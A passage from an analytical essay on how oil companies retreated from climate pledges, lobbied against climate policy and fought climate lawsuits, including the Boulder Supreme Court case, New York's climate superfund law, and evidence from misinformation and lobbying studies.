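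The argument about demand has some force. BP suggested in 2020 that oil demand might already have peaked, but by 2023 the world was using more than it had before the pandemic. ExxonMobil goes further and claims that if one company cuts production, this has no effect on consumption because another company will replace the oil. That is too strong. Less supply raises the price a little, so rivals produce more but customers also buy less. For small changes:

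Fall in world consumption per barrel withheld = d ÷ (d + s)

Here *d* measures how strongly customers respond to the price, and *s* how strongly rival producers do. If *d* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.3, each barrel left in the ground lowers consumption by 0.4 barrels. A single company can therefore reduce consumption, but by less than half of the sales it gives up.

Differences in returns explain more of the retreat. Li and colleagues found that producing oil and gas typically brought in 70 to 85% of these companies' earnings, and that large renewable projects are generally less profitable for them. BP's investors were unhappy with its share price, and the activist fund Elliott Management had built a large stake by early 2025. Lower returns are a good reason for an oil company not to build wind farms, which other firms may run better, but a weaker reason to expand drilling, because the company can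 also let its output decline and pay the money to shareholders.

The argument that policy set the pace fits the record least well. In August 2022, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, with generous subsidies for carbon capture and hydrogen. If policy had set the pace, BP and Shell should have moved faster. Instead, after a year of record profits from high oil and gas prices, BP made its first retreat six months after the law passed, and Shell followed in the summer of 2023. Policy does help to explain some later decisions, since Congress and President Trump cut many clean energy subsidies in 2025.

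BP probably believed in its 2020 plan, or at least in the forecast of falling demand behind it, since few companies would alarm their shareholders with a 40% cut in output just for publicity. But when the forecast proved wrong and keeping the promise would have been expensive, BP's board could legally drop it.

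## Lobbying and legal defences against binding rules

BP's board could abandon its 2020 plan because nobody outside the company could enforce it. Laws and court judgments are harder to abandon, so companies have good reason to prevent them. Much of their effort to do so concerns procedure, such as which level of government may legislate and which court may try a case. A company can win these disputes without persuading anyone that its product is harmless.

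### Who pays for climate lobbying

Organisations that lobby the American federal government must regularly report how much they spend and which issues they work on. Robert Brulle, who had earlier added up the income of contrarian think tanks, used these reports in *The climate lobby* (2018). He estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying on climate legislation between 2000 and 2016, or about 4% of all federal lobbying. His totals for the main sectors were:

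| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000–2016 |
|---|---|
| Electric utilities | $554 million |
| Fossil fuel companies | $370 million |
| Transport | $252 million |
| Renewable energy | $79 million |
| Environmental organisations | $48 million |

The first three sectors outspent the last two by about nine to one. Spending rose when a law seemed likely to pass and was highest around the 2009 cap-and-trade bill.

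These sums do not measure opposition to climate legislation. The reports give one total for all the issues an organisation lobbied on, so Brulle estimated how much of it concerned climate. Some of the biggest spenders also supported such legislation. The utility Exelon, which owned many nuclear plants, backed the 2009 bill because a carbon price would hurt its coal-burning rivals. The nine-to-one ratio is better evidence of who had access to senators than of what they lobbied for.

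OpenSecrets, which compiles the same reports, put the oil and gas industry's federal lobbying spending on all subjects at about $175 million in 2009 and $150 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is about $280,000 per member of Congress and excludes advertising, campaign donations and state lobbying.

### Trade associations that oppose what their members support

In 2019 the Trump administration proposed to stop directly regulating methane leaks from oil and gas wells. ExxonMobil, Shell and BP publicly asked it to keep federal methane rules. The API, to which all three belonged, supported the proposal, and the administration adopted it in 2020. The three companies could tell investors that they favoured regulation while their dues helped pay for lobbying against it.

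One innocent explanation is that a trade association has hundreds of members, and small drillers, for whom checking old wells for leaks is expensive, had more to lose from the methane rules than ExxonMobil did. No single member controls the association's position, and a company that resigns also loses its influence over technical standards. But large members pay much of the budget and can threaten to leave. Total left the API in January 2021, citing disagreements over climate policy, including the methane rules. Two months later the API endorsed a carbon price, after three decades of commissioning studies against one, but later that year it opposed a fee on methane leaks that Congress was considering.

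Companies also pay for campaigns against particular versions of a policy they support in general. In 2018, voters in Washington state rejected a fee on carbon emissions. BP, which said it supported carbon pricing, gave about $13 million of the more than $31 million that opponents raised. BP called the fee badly designed because it exempted several of the state's largest polluters. The criticism was fair, but BP had not spent anywhere near $13 million promoting a better design.

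### State laws that stop cities from limiting gas

In July 2019 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to ban gas pipes in most new buildings. Gas utilities went to the state legislatures, which was cheaper than fighting similar proposals one city at a time. In February 2020 Arizona, with the support of its largest gas utility, prohibited its cities from restricting gas connections, although none had yet done so. About half the states have since passed similar laws.

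Supporters of these laws argue that homeowners should be free to choose their fuel and that builders should not face different rules in every town. Both are normal reasons for a statewide rule. But a state that only wanted uniform rules could set its own limit on gas, and these laws leave it with none.

Berkeley's ban failed for a different reason. The California Restaurant Association sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that a 1975 federal law on appliance energy efficiency preempted, or overrode, the city's rule. Berkeley agreed to repeal the ban in 2024. In 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the same argument when gas and construction groups used it to challenge that state's limits on gas in new buildings.

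### ExxonMobil's victory in New York

In October 2019, the first American climate case against an oil company went to trial. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, accused ExxonMobil of misleading shareholders about its proxy cost of carbon, the assumed price it had described in its 2014 report. James's office said the company often used lower figures in its own planning than it gave investors, which made projects look safer.

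ExxonMobil replied that the two figures served different purposes. It used the proxy cost to estimate how climate policies would affect worldwide demand for oil and gas, and the lower figure to estimate what a particular project would have to pay for its own emissions.

Justice Barry Ostrager, who heard the case without a jury, ruled for ExxonMobil that December. He found that James had not proved any misstatement important enough to mislead a reasonable investor. She lost clearly even though New York's securities law did not require her to prove intent. She had called no investor who claimed to have been misled.

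Ostrager stressed that he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for contributing to climate change. He did not rule on whether the company had deceived the public about climate science, or whether its products had harmed anyone. ExxonMobil can fairly cite the case against people who call its carbon accounting a fraud, but the case has little bearing on the advertisements of the 1990s.

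### Deceptive marketing or global emissions

Eleven states and dozens of cities and counties are now suing oil companies over climate damage. Most of these are tort suits, in which a court can order someone to pay for a harm they wrongfully caused. Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* lists trespass, conspiracy and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares) among their claims.

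Boulder argues that the companies knew their products would warm the planet, as their internal documents show, and misled the public about it. It says people therefore bought more fossil fuel than they otherwise would have, and that the extra emissions contributed to the fires and heat Boulder now has to pay for.

The companies deny wrongdoing. They also argue that even if they misled people, a state court can't hear the case, because a jury that awards damages for climate change is in effect regulating emissions worldwide. They say the link between an advertisement and a fire in Colorado depends on billions of customers elsewhere, and that only the federal government can handle such a matter.

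The size of the damages would show which description is more accurate. Suppose climate change has cost a county $100 million, a company's products caused 3% of the world's emissions, and deception accounts for a twentieth of its sales:

If the company pays for all its emissions: $100 million × 3% = $3 million

If it pays only for the sales it won by deception: $3 million × 5% = $150,000

The larger award would work much like a charge on emissions, and the smaller one like ordinary damages for misleading customers. Boulder could reasonably ask for more than the smaller sum, because manufactured doubt may also have delayed laws that would have cut everybody's emissions. A jury would then have to estimate what Congress would have done if the companies had been honest.

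Honolulu has come closest to trying such a case. It accuses Sunoco and other companies of contributing to extreme weather and rising seas. Green's *The Supreme Court Case That Could End Local Climate Suits* reports that Hawaii's supreme court let the suit proceed in 2023 and that the US Supreme Court refused to hear the companies' appeal in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*, the trial judge has since denied the companies' request to decide the case without a trial. In May 2026 a judge also rejected the Trump administration's attempt to block the suit.

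Other governments have lost. State courts dismissed suits by Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey on the ground that federal law preempts them.

### Suncor v. Boulder

In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled that federal law did not preempt Boulder's claims against Exxon and Suncor. The companies appealed with the Trump administration's support, and on 23 February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026)). Michael Gerrard, a climate law expert at Columbia University, called this a bad sign for Boulder because the court usually reverses the decisions it reviews.

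Eight justices heard the case on 5 October. Justice Samuel Alito had recused himself the week before without giving a reason. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* notes that he had reported owning shares in two other energy companies, ConocoPhillips and Phillips 66. If the justices split 4–4, the Colorado ruling will stand and Boulder's suit will go ahead.

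Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly pointed to four of the court's decisions since 1972, which he thinks make pollution that crosses state lines a federal matter. One from 1987 shows why the companies like these precedents. Vermont residents sued a New York paper mill that was polluting Lake Champlain. The court held that they could sue under the law of New York, where the pollution started, but not under the law of Vermont, where it did the damage. Colorado is in Vermont's position in the climate case. However, the precedent fits imperfectly because carbon dioxide comes from everywhere and no single state's law governs its source.

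Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, answered that the suit was about marketing, which the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, does not regulate. Under that theory, he said, the companies could still sell as much fuel as properly informed customers wanted. Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to the suits over tobacco and opioids, which state courts were allowed to hear. But Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* reports that even liberal justices asked whether damages for deceptive marketing would have the same effect as an order to cut emissions. Boulder's position is weaker than Russell suggested because its complaint challenges the production of fossil fuels as well as their marketing.

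The justices may not answer any of this, because the Supreme Court can generally review a state court's decision only when it is final, and Boulder's suit has not reached trial. The case came up through a special Colorado procedure that lets the state's highest court step in early. Justices Clarence Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned whether the Colorado decision was final enough, according to the National Law Review. If it wasn't, the suit goes back to Colorado, and the companies can raise the same defence again after a verdict.

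If the companies win under the Clean Air Act, Congress could undo the ruling by amending the law to permit such suits, but it would have much more trouble undoing a ruling that the Constitution forbids them. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* described the justices as reluctant to rule on constitutional grounds, although they doubted that the suits could survive.

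The court had not ruled by 20 November 2026 (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026, *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*). Its decision should arrive by the summer of 2027.

### The New York and Vermont superfund laws

Two states have tried to make oil companies pay for climate damage without having to prove that the companies deceived anyone. Vermont passed a climate superfund law in May 2024, and New York followed that December. Both laws are modelled on the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste.

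New York's law covers companies whose fossil fuels caused more than a billion tons of greenhouse gas emissions worldwide between 2000 and 2024. Together they would pay $75 billion over 25 years, each in proportion to its share of the emissions, for sewers, roads, power lines and other protection against a warmer climate. A company responsible for 5% of the emissions would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year.

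Twenty-two states sued to stop New York's Climate Change Superfund Act, along with the American Petroleum Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. On 31 August 2026 Judge Brenda Sannes, an Obama appointee, ruled that the Clean Air Act preempts it. She relied heavily on a 2021 decision in which a federal appeals court threw out New York City's climate suit, and saw "very little daylight" between the two cases (Mondaq's *U.S. District Court Strikes New York Climate Change Superfund Act* (2026)). On 23 September Judge Kevin Castel reached the same result in the federal government's parallel case, adding that the law interferes with foreign policy. New York and its opponents have jointly asked Sannes to enter a final judgment, which would let the state appeal.

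Patrick Parenteau, an environmental law professor in Vermont, thinks Sannes was wrong to feel bound by the 2021 decision, according to Mother Jones' *A federal judge just killed New York's $75 billion climate bill* (2026). The law's supporters also say it doesn't regulate emissions because it charges only for past ones. This makes economic sense, since an oil company can't reduce its bill for 2000 to 2024 by pumping less oil today. The charge therefore gives it no direct reason to change what it does now, though it might still produce less if it expected states to keep passing such laws.

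Vermont's law was still before a federal court in September, and no ruling had been reported by late November. Mother Jones' *Judges keep striking down climate laws. Some states are fighting back* (2026) describes lawmakers in several other states going ahead with their own bills. The two New York rulings do not bind those states, but the Supreme Court's decision in the Boulder case might.

### The proposed liability shield

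Congress could end all of these disputes by giving the companies immunity. In April 2026 Representative Harriet Hageman and Senator Ted Cruz introduced the Stop Climate Shakedowns Act. It would dismiss the pending climate suits, bar new ones, cancel the superfund laws and give the federal government sole authority over greenhouse gases. According to Mother Jones' *GOP lawmakers are pushing "alarming" bills to shield Big Oil* (2026), the API had named stopping "abusive" climate suits as a top priority for the year, and both the API and ConocoPhillips had lobbied Congress on a draft of such a law in 2025.

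Cruz says environmental groups are using meritless suits to bankrupt American energy companies and raise prices. But courts can dismiss plainly meritless suits, so the companies would hardly need a new law to stop them. A better argument for the bill is that defending dozens of suits is expensive even for a company that wins them all, and one large verdict could force a settlement.

Supporters' model is a 2005 law that protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products. The comparison is weak because a gun maker can blame the criminal who misused the gun, whereas oil warms the planet when customers use it as the seller intended.

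The House Judiciary Committee scheduled the bill for consideration on 16 September, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Big Oil Immunity Bill Will Be Considered in House Committee Wednesday*, but it did not leave the committee. Democrats gained seats in November. IBTimes UK's *Republican Bill Would Dismiss Existing Climate Lawsuits Against Oil Giants* reports that campaigners fear Republicans will attach the liability shield to another bill before the new Congress meets.

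The states have moved faster. Utah has a shield law in effect. In May, Green (2026) wrote in *Congress Once Shielded Gun Makers. Now It’s Fossil Fuel Companies’ Turn* that Tennessee's would take effect in the summer. In August the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for conservative state legislators, approved a shield law for other states to copy.

Legal immunity for oil companies is unpopular. Common Dreams' *75% of Likely US Voters Oppose Giving Big Oil Immunity* reports a poll by the progressive group Data for Progress in which 67% of Republicans were also opposed. But the question referred to "the damages they have caused", so its wording treated the companies as guilty before respondents could say whether they should pay.

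### Eight years without a trial

Boulder's suit shows how long a company can put off a trial even when it keeps losing:

- April 2018: Boulder sues in a Colorado court. The companies soon move the case to federal court.
- September 2019: a federal judge sends it back. The companies appeal.
- July 2020: the appeals court rules against them.
- May 2021: the Supreme Court tells the appeals court to consider more of the companies' arguments, after siding with oil companies in a similar case from Baltimore.
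- February 2022: the appeals court rules against them again.
- April 2023: the Supreme Court declines to hear another appeal.
- June 2024: the Colorado trial judge refuses to dismiss the suit.
- May 2025: the Colorado Supreme Court agrees with him.

The two sides spent the first five years arguing about which court should hear the case. When the Supreme Court heard arguments in October 2026, no jury had yet considered whether the companies deceived anyone.

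The delay also limits what the public can learn. Before a trial, each side must give the other its relevant documents and let lawyers question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Judges often postpone discovery while they decide whether to dismiss a case, since the work would be wasted if they did. A company can therefore keep its files closed for years even if it loses every ruling. The tobacco litigation suggests how much might come out. Minnesota sued the cigarette makers in 1994, and by the time they settled in 1998 it had forced them to produce tens of millions of pages.

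Delay is worth money as well. If a company can earn 7% a year on its investments, a $1 billion judgment that it pays eight years late costs it much less:

$1 billion ÷ 1.07⁸ = $582 million

Courts can take away this advantage by adding interest to the damages, but they can't recover testimony lost when retired executives forget events or witnesses die.

One case can also delay many others. A New Jersey court paused that state's appeal until the Supreme Court decides Boulder's case, and a federal judge in Washington state paused a class action over insurance premiums. But judges sometimes refuse to wait. On 24 November 2026 a Washington appeals court official denied oil companies an early appeal against two Native American tribes (Adlin (2026), in *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*).

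Russell, Boulder's lawyer, blames the lost years on the companies' meritless efforts to get the suit out of state court. His criticism is reasonable for the first five years. Federal appeals courts across the country rejected the companies' reasons for moving such suits, and the companies kept making the same arguments. But their win in the Baltimore case entitled them to a second hearing in the Boulder case.

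### Whether the constitutional defence is legitimate

The preemption defence has much better support. An appeals court accepted it in 2021, two federal judges accepted it in 2026, and several state courts have dismissed suits because of it. A company is entitled to use a defence that so many judges accept, whatever its advertisements said in 1997.

The companies' objection to Boulder's suit also rests on a serious principle. Their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, told the justices that if Boulder can sue, so can some 90,000 other local governments. Juries in a few of them could then decide how much the whole country pays for oil, although voters elsewhere never elected anyone involved. The Justice Department asked in an uninvited brief whether one city may use one state's law to dictate how the world handles a global problem, and Isaac quotes the brief with approval in *The Hidden Tax On Your Energy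 Bill That No One Voted For*. Supporters of Boulder's suit might see the force of this objection if a Texas county sued wind farm companies under Texas law for raising electricity prices in other states.

The defence would leave people who have suffered damage with almost no legal remedy. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law, which judges make rather than Congress, in suits over greenhouse gases from power plants. If the act also blocks suits under state law, no court can award damages for climate change unless Congress passes a new law. The companies and the Trump administration think that when Congress is silent, states need its permission to hear these claims, while Boulder thinks states keep their traditional powers until Congress takes them away.

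The administration has made the federal argument harder to accept. It tells the courts that greenhouse gases are a federal responsibility, but it has repealed the finding that allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to limit those from vehicles. Sannes held that this made no difference, because Congress gave the agency its authority and the states do not regain their own when the agency declines to act (Mondaq's *District Court Finds New York’s Climate Change Superfund Act Preempted*). That is a respectable reading of the law, but in practice it means neither level of government regulates the emissions.

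A company that objected only to having fifty different state policies could propose a national one, such as a carbon price or a federal fund for climate damage. The API endorsed a carbon price in 2021. The shield bill it praised in 2026 would give the federal government sole authority over greenhouse gases, but none of the bill's four main provisions would require the government to use that authority.

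## How much delay these tactics caused

Congress has never passed a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions, and critics often blame the oil companies for that. Their case depends on three claims: that the industry's messages changed what people believed, that its lobbying changed which laws passed, and that the laws it stopped would have lowered emissions. Experiments can test the claim about beliefs, but the other two are harder to test because they concern laws that never took effect.

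### Whether doubt changed beliefs

Psychologists measure the effect of a misleading message by showing it to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues ran a much-cited experiment of this kind, reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017). They first asked 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science. People found the claim that scientists disagree the most familiar and convincing. The claim came from a petition against the science, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists.

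The researchers then recruited 2,167 people online. Before and after the test, each person estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Before the test, the average estimate was about 72%.

| What people saw | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A word puzzle | +0.4 |
| A chart showing that 97% of climate scientists agree | +19.7 |
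| The petition | −9.0 |
| The chart, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The chart, a short warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The chart, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The warnings are examples of inoculation, which means telling people about a misleading argument and refuting it before they meet it. Without a warning, the petition wiped out the chart's effect. The detailed warning preserved about two-thirds of that effect. It pointed out that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. But the petition had no notable effect on whether people thought climate change was happening or how much they worried about it.

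Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) examined support for climate policy more closely in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. They showed some of their 714 American participants a mock news article that gave contrarians as much space as mainstream scientists. Those readers estimated scientific agreement at 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in the control group, but supported climate policy about as much. In a separate experiment with 392 people, the petition lowered the average estimate from 54.5% to 44.5% and the average score for policy support from 3.60 to 3.44, but neither change was statistically significant. Its main effect was to polarize participants, as strong supporters of free markets moved away from the science and people who distrusted markets moved towards it. A warning about an old cigarette advertisement that cited the approval of 20,679 physicians prevented this split,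 even though the warning didn't mention the petition.

The second experiment had fewer than 100 people in each group, too few to settle whether doubt weakens support for policy. The published averages are compatible with anything from a rise of about 0.07 in policy support to a fall of about 0.39.

A larger study, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023), found clearer harm. It tested 6,816 people with 20 real tweets that attacked climate science or climate action. The tweets lowered belief in climate change by 0.16 standard deviations and positive feelings about climate action by 0.33. A person at the 50th percentile would fall to about the 44th for belief and the 37th for feelings. Participants also did less in a task with real environmental consequences. Six kinds of inoculation gave almost no protection,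 probably because they were general reminders, such as that climate scientists are trustworthy, rather than rebuttals of particular claims.

### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,825 people for up to a month after warning them about the petition. The protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days, when the evidence for any effect was weak. People who remembered the warning best resisted the petition best. The study didn't measure how long the petition's own effect lasts, but people presumably forget a misleading message too.

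Companies can make up for forgetting by repeating their claims. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which claims seemed truer to people who had encountered them before, even when the claims contradicted their beliefs. Mobil and ExxonMobil ran climate advertorials in the *New York Times* for about two decades, so a test of a single exposure could easily underestimate the advertorials' influence.

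The closest test of a real company campaign used "The Future of Energy", a 2018 ExxonMobil advertisement about algae fuel. The *Times*'s advertising studio wrote it to look like a news article, as part of a $5 million campaign. Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions* reports that 1,045 Americans took part in the experiment, published in 2025. People who never saw the advertisement were the least likely to accept its claims. The label "Paid Post by ExxonMobil" more than doubled participants' chance of recognising it as an advertisement. But Alison Gold, writing for the university, reports that those who saw the label were still just as likely to agree that companies like ExxonMobil were investing heavily in becoming greener. A warning written as an invented post by the United Nations secretary-general worked better.

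Michelle Amazeen, who led the study, calls it causal evidence that could help the governments suing oil companies. The causal evidence is only that reading the advertisement once changed people's survey answers, and some of those answers were partly correct. For example, one survey statement was that ExxonMobil was investing heavily in fuels like algae, and its algae research was serious. The advertisement misled readers mainly about scale, because the promised 10,000 barrels a day would have equalled 0.2% of ExxonMobil's refining capacity.

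### From an experiment to a country

We can't directly measure how much delay the industry's advertisements caused, because we can't observe the last thirty years in an America that never saw them. Cook and colleagues cite surveys in which the public thought that only 57 to 67% of climate scientists agreed about human-caused warming, when the real figure was around 97%. A successful campaign of doubt would produce that gap, but so would journalists' habit of quoting both sides and most people's lack of interest in the subject.

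The gap may also matter less for policy than campaigners on both sides have assumed. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* reports an experiment in which accurate information about scientific agreement changed beliefs in the short run, but made people no more willing to support action or donate money. If correcting people's beliefs about scientific agreement does so little for policy, misleading them about it may not have done much harm on its own.

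Doubt probably had more influence through politicians. Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, cite research which found that extreme weather and scientific information had little effect on overall public concern about climate change, while political leaders and advocacy groups had a considerable effect. An advertorial that reached a few hundred members of Congress and their staff could therefore have mattered even if ordinary readers soon forgot it, though none of these experiments tested legislators.

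### What lobbying did to the 2009 bill

The House's cap-and-trade bill of 2009, known as Waxman–Markey after its sponsors, is the best case for measuring the effect of lobbying on a law. By the summer of 2010 its supporters were only a handful of Senate votes short, according to Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Companies had spent more than $700 million lobbying on it. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated what that money achieved, in four steps:

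1. They took the bill's chance of becoming law from a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass.
2. They checked how each company's share price moved when that chance rose or fell. If the shares tended to fall as the bill became more likely, investors expected the company to lose from it.
3. They compared each company's expected gain or loss with its spending on lobbying.
4. They fitted the results to a model in which companies on each side lobby for their own benefit, and calculated how the bill would have fared if nobody had lobbied.

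A made-up example shows how the share prices work. Suppose the bill's chance rises from 40% to 50%, and shares in a $20 billion company fall by 0.5% more than the market. Going from no chance to certainty would be a change ten times as large, so investors expect the law to cost the company:

0.5% ÷ 0.10 = 5% of its value, or $1 billion

This method has the great advantage of not relying on what companies say. The industry's consultants had published frightening cost estimates for years, but investors had a reason to estimate the cost accurately because they lost their own money if they misjudged it.

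Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds*, names Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers. General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric expected to gain and were among the biggest spenders. The two sides spent similar amounts, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode do not know why, though they suggest that losers may have been better organised. In total, lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42% according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Earlier research had valued the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion worldwide, so the expected damage from lobbying was:

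$467 billion × 0.13 = about $60 billion

On these figures the bill had a 45% chance of failing even if nobody had lobbied. Since we know that it failed, we can also ask how likely it is that lobbying made the difference. If lobbying never rescued the bill in circumstances where it would otherwise have failed, the answer is:

13 ÷ 58 = 22%

Lobbying was therefore a serious obstacle but probably not the deciding one, if the model is right.

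Several assumptions could be wrong. Bettors may have misjudged the bill's chances, and other news may have moved the market and a company's shares at the same time. The 13 points also come from a theory of how companies behave, not from observing lobbyists change senators' votes. The $60 billion estimate covers only climate damage, so it doesn't subtract what the bill would have cost companies and their customers.

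The figure is also a poor measure of what the fossil fuel industry did. It includes lobbying by aircraft makers and supermarkets, but it leaves out advertising and think tanks, and because it relies on share prices, it cannot cover privately owned firms such as Koch Industries. Meng lists other common explanations for the bill's failure: Senator Ted Kennedy's death, which left the Democrats without the majority they needed to end a filibuster; President Obama's decision to put health care first; and the rise of the Tea Party. The Tea Party's rise was partly connected to the industry, since Americans for Prosperity, a Koch-backed group, helped organise its rallies and campaigned against the bill.

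### Laws that passed and then shrank

In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes follows four American states, Texas, Arizona, Ohio and Kansas, over many years. By 2009, all four required utilities to use some renewable energy. Stokes argues that opponents often let such laws through because nobody could foresee how much they would change the market. Once wind and solar power started to grow, utilities and fossil fuel companies saw what they stood to lose and fought back.

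Ohio's legislature passed its requirement almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it in 2019. Kansas made its target voluntary in 2015. In Arizona, the parent company of the largest utility spent $10.7 million on the 2014 election of the officials who regulate the utility, and admitted this only in 2019. After Stokes's book came out, the utility FirstEnergy admitted funding a bribery scheme of about $60 million behind Ohio's 2019 law, which also subsidised nuclear and coal plants, and a jury convicted the former speaker of the Ohio House in 2023.

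These reversals are better evidence of obstruction than a law that never passed. Wind and solar power were getting cheaper when the states retreated, so rising costs can't explain the reversals. States had always been able to leave the work to others, so that can't explain the timing either. But Republicans also made large gains in state elections in 2010, and many of the new legislators already favored the rollbacks. Stokes studied four states where opponents fought hard, while other states kept their targets or raised them.

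Matto Mildenberger made a similar argument in *Carbon Captured* (2020), which focuses on Norway, the United States and Australia. He found that polluting industries usually have allies in both main parties, because employers have influence on the right and industrial unions on the left. These industries therefore still have allies in government after the other party takes power. Norway taxed carbon in 1991 but spared much of its heavy industry. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government abolished it two years later.

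Mildenberger's cases support the claim that incumbents slow climate policy, but they provide less evidence about manufactured doubt, because a union that defends its members' jobs inside a governing party doesn't need to dispute the science. Srivastav and Rafaty describe something similar in Europe, where polluting industries endorsed the emissions trading scheme partly to prevent stricter rules, and then negotiated free permits.

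### Other explanations for slow progress

Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, note that many people see free riding, or leaving the effort to others, as a key obstacle to climate policy. The theory predicts weak policy rather than none. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and a tenth of that falls on one country, a selfish government there will still pay for any cut that costs less than $10 a tonne.

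Under the free-riding theory, large countries should do more because they suffer more of the damage from their own emissions. Yet Sweden, with about 0.1% of the world's people, taxes carbon at well over $100 a tonne, while the United States has no national carbon price. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed data, archives and interviews and judged the evidence for free riding weak compared with the theory's influence. They think fights within countries over who wins and loses explain more. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, objected to this reading of the theory, and Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Early action by a few countries cannot refute the theory, which allows for such action when it is cheap. But free riding does not explain why Ohio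 cut its target while other states raised theirs, because every state gains almost nothing from cutting its own emissions.

Voters' dislike of visible costs may explain some of the delay. In 2016, Washington state voters rejected a carbon tax that would have returned the money through other tax cuts, by 59% to 41%. Opponents had spent less than $2 million, and the big oil companies mostly stayed out of the campaign. Two years later, voters rejected a carbon fee by 57% to 43%, after BP and other opponents spent more than fifteen times as much as the tax's opponents had. If industry money had been decisive, the fee should have done much worse than the tax. Many environmental groups disliked the tax and supported the fee, which complicates the comparison, but it suggests that a carbon price can lose even when oil companies spend little against it. Voters don't always reject carbon pricing, though.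 In 2024, 62% of Washington's voters chose to keep a cap-and-trade law that their legislature had passed.

Solar power was far too expensive in the 1990s to replace coal, and any honest government would have hesitated to rely on it. This high cost explains the slow progress before about 2010 much better than the reversals afterwards. The cost was also partly a result of weak policy, because solar panels became cheap after Germany and other countries subsidised them and manufacturers learned to mass-produce them. Some other alternatives already existed. France raised nuclear power from under a tenth of its electricity to about three-quarters between the early 1970s and 1990, for reasons unrelated to the climate.

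**State-owned producers.** Climate policy can clearly be slow without American-style campaigns. China accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in the world's fossil fuel emissions since 2000, and such campaigns weren't needed there. Srivastav and Rafaty point out that China's provincial politics favours high-carbon prestige projects, and that India's government owns most of Coal India, the world's largest coal company. A government that owns a coal company shares the industry's interests without being lobbied.

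American obstruction may still have affected other countries. Meng writes that negotiators made the Paris Agreement's pledges voluntary partly so that the United States could join without a climate law. If the Senate had passed the 2009 bill, American diplomats could have asked for more. China and India would probably have refused binding limits anyway while their economies were growing so fast.

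### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A better study would cover every serious climate bill in many countries, including the bills that failed, and record how much each would have cost local incumbents, how popular it was and what clean energy cost at the time. If obstruction matters, popular bills should fail more often where incumbents have more to lose. Even this study would have a weakness, because a country with large coal mines has a stronger lobby and also loses more from a carbon price.

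Studying sudden changes in lobbying would help with that problem. A court might force a utility to reveal secret donations, or a company might leave a trade association for reasons unrelated to a particular bill. If legislators then voted differently while their voters and energy prices stayed the same, the change in lobbying would be the most likely reason. Stokes's comparisons over time come closest to this kind of evidence. Meng and Rode can separate winners from losers but study only one bill. The message experiments randomise exposure but measure only opinions.

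### Whether the missing laws would have cut emissions

The 2009 bill would have required American emissions to fall to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. By 2019 they had fallen by about 13% without the bill, mainly because cheap gas, wind and solar power replaced coal. In 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, they were around 20% below the 2005 level. The bill would therefore have required only slightly larger cuts in its first decade than those that happened anyway, although companies could have saved unused permits for later. Most forecasts from 2009 missed the boom in cheap gas. If the forecasts behind the $467 billion also missed it, they overstated the early benefits.

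The bill would have had more effect after 2020 if later Congresses had kept it. But an early law does not guarantee large cuts in emissions. Norway had taxed carbon for almost three decades by 2019, yet its emissions that year were only slightly lower than in 1990, partly because it was producing much more oil and gas. If incumbents weaken a law before it passes, it can look like a defeat for them but change very little.

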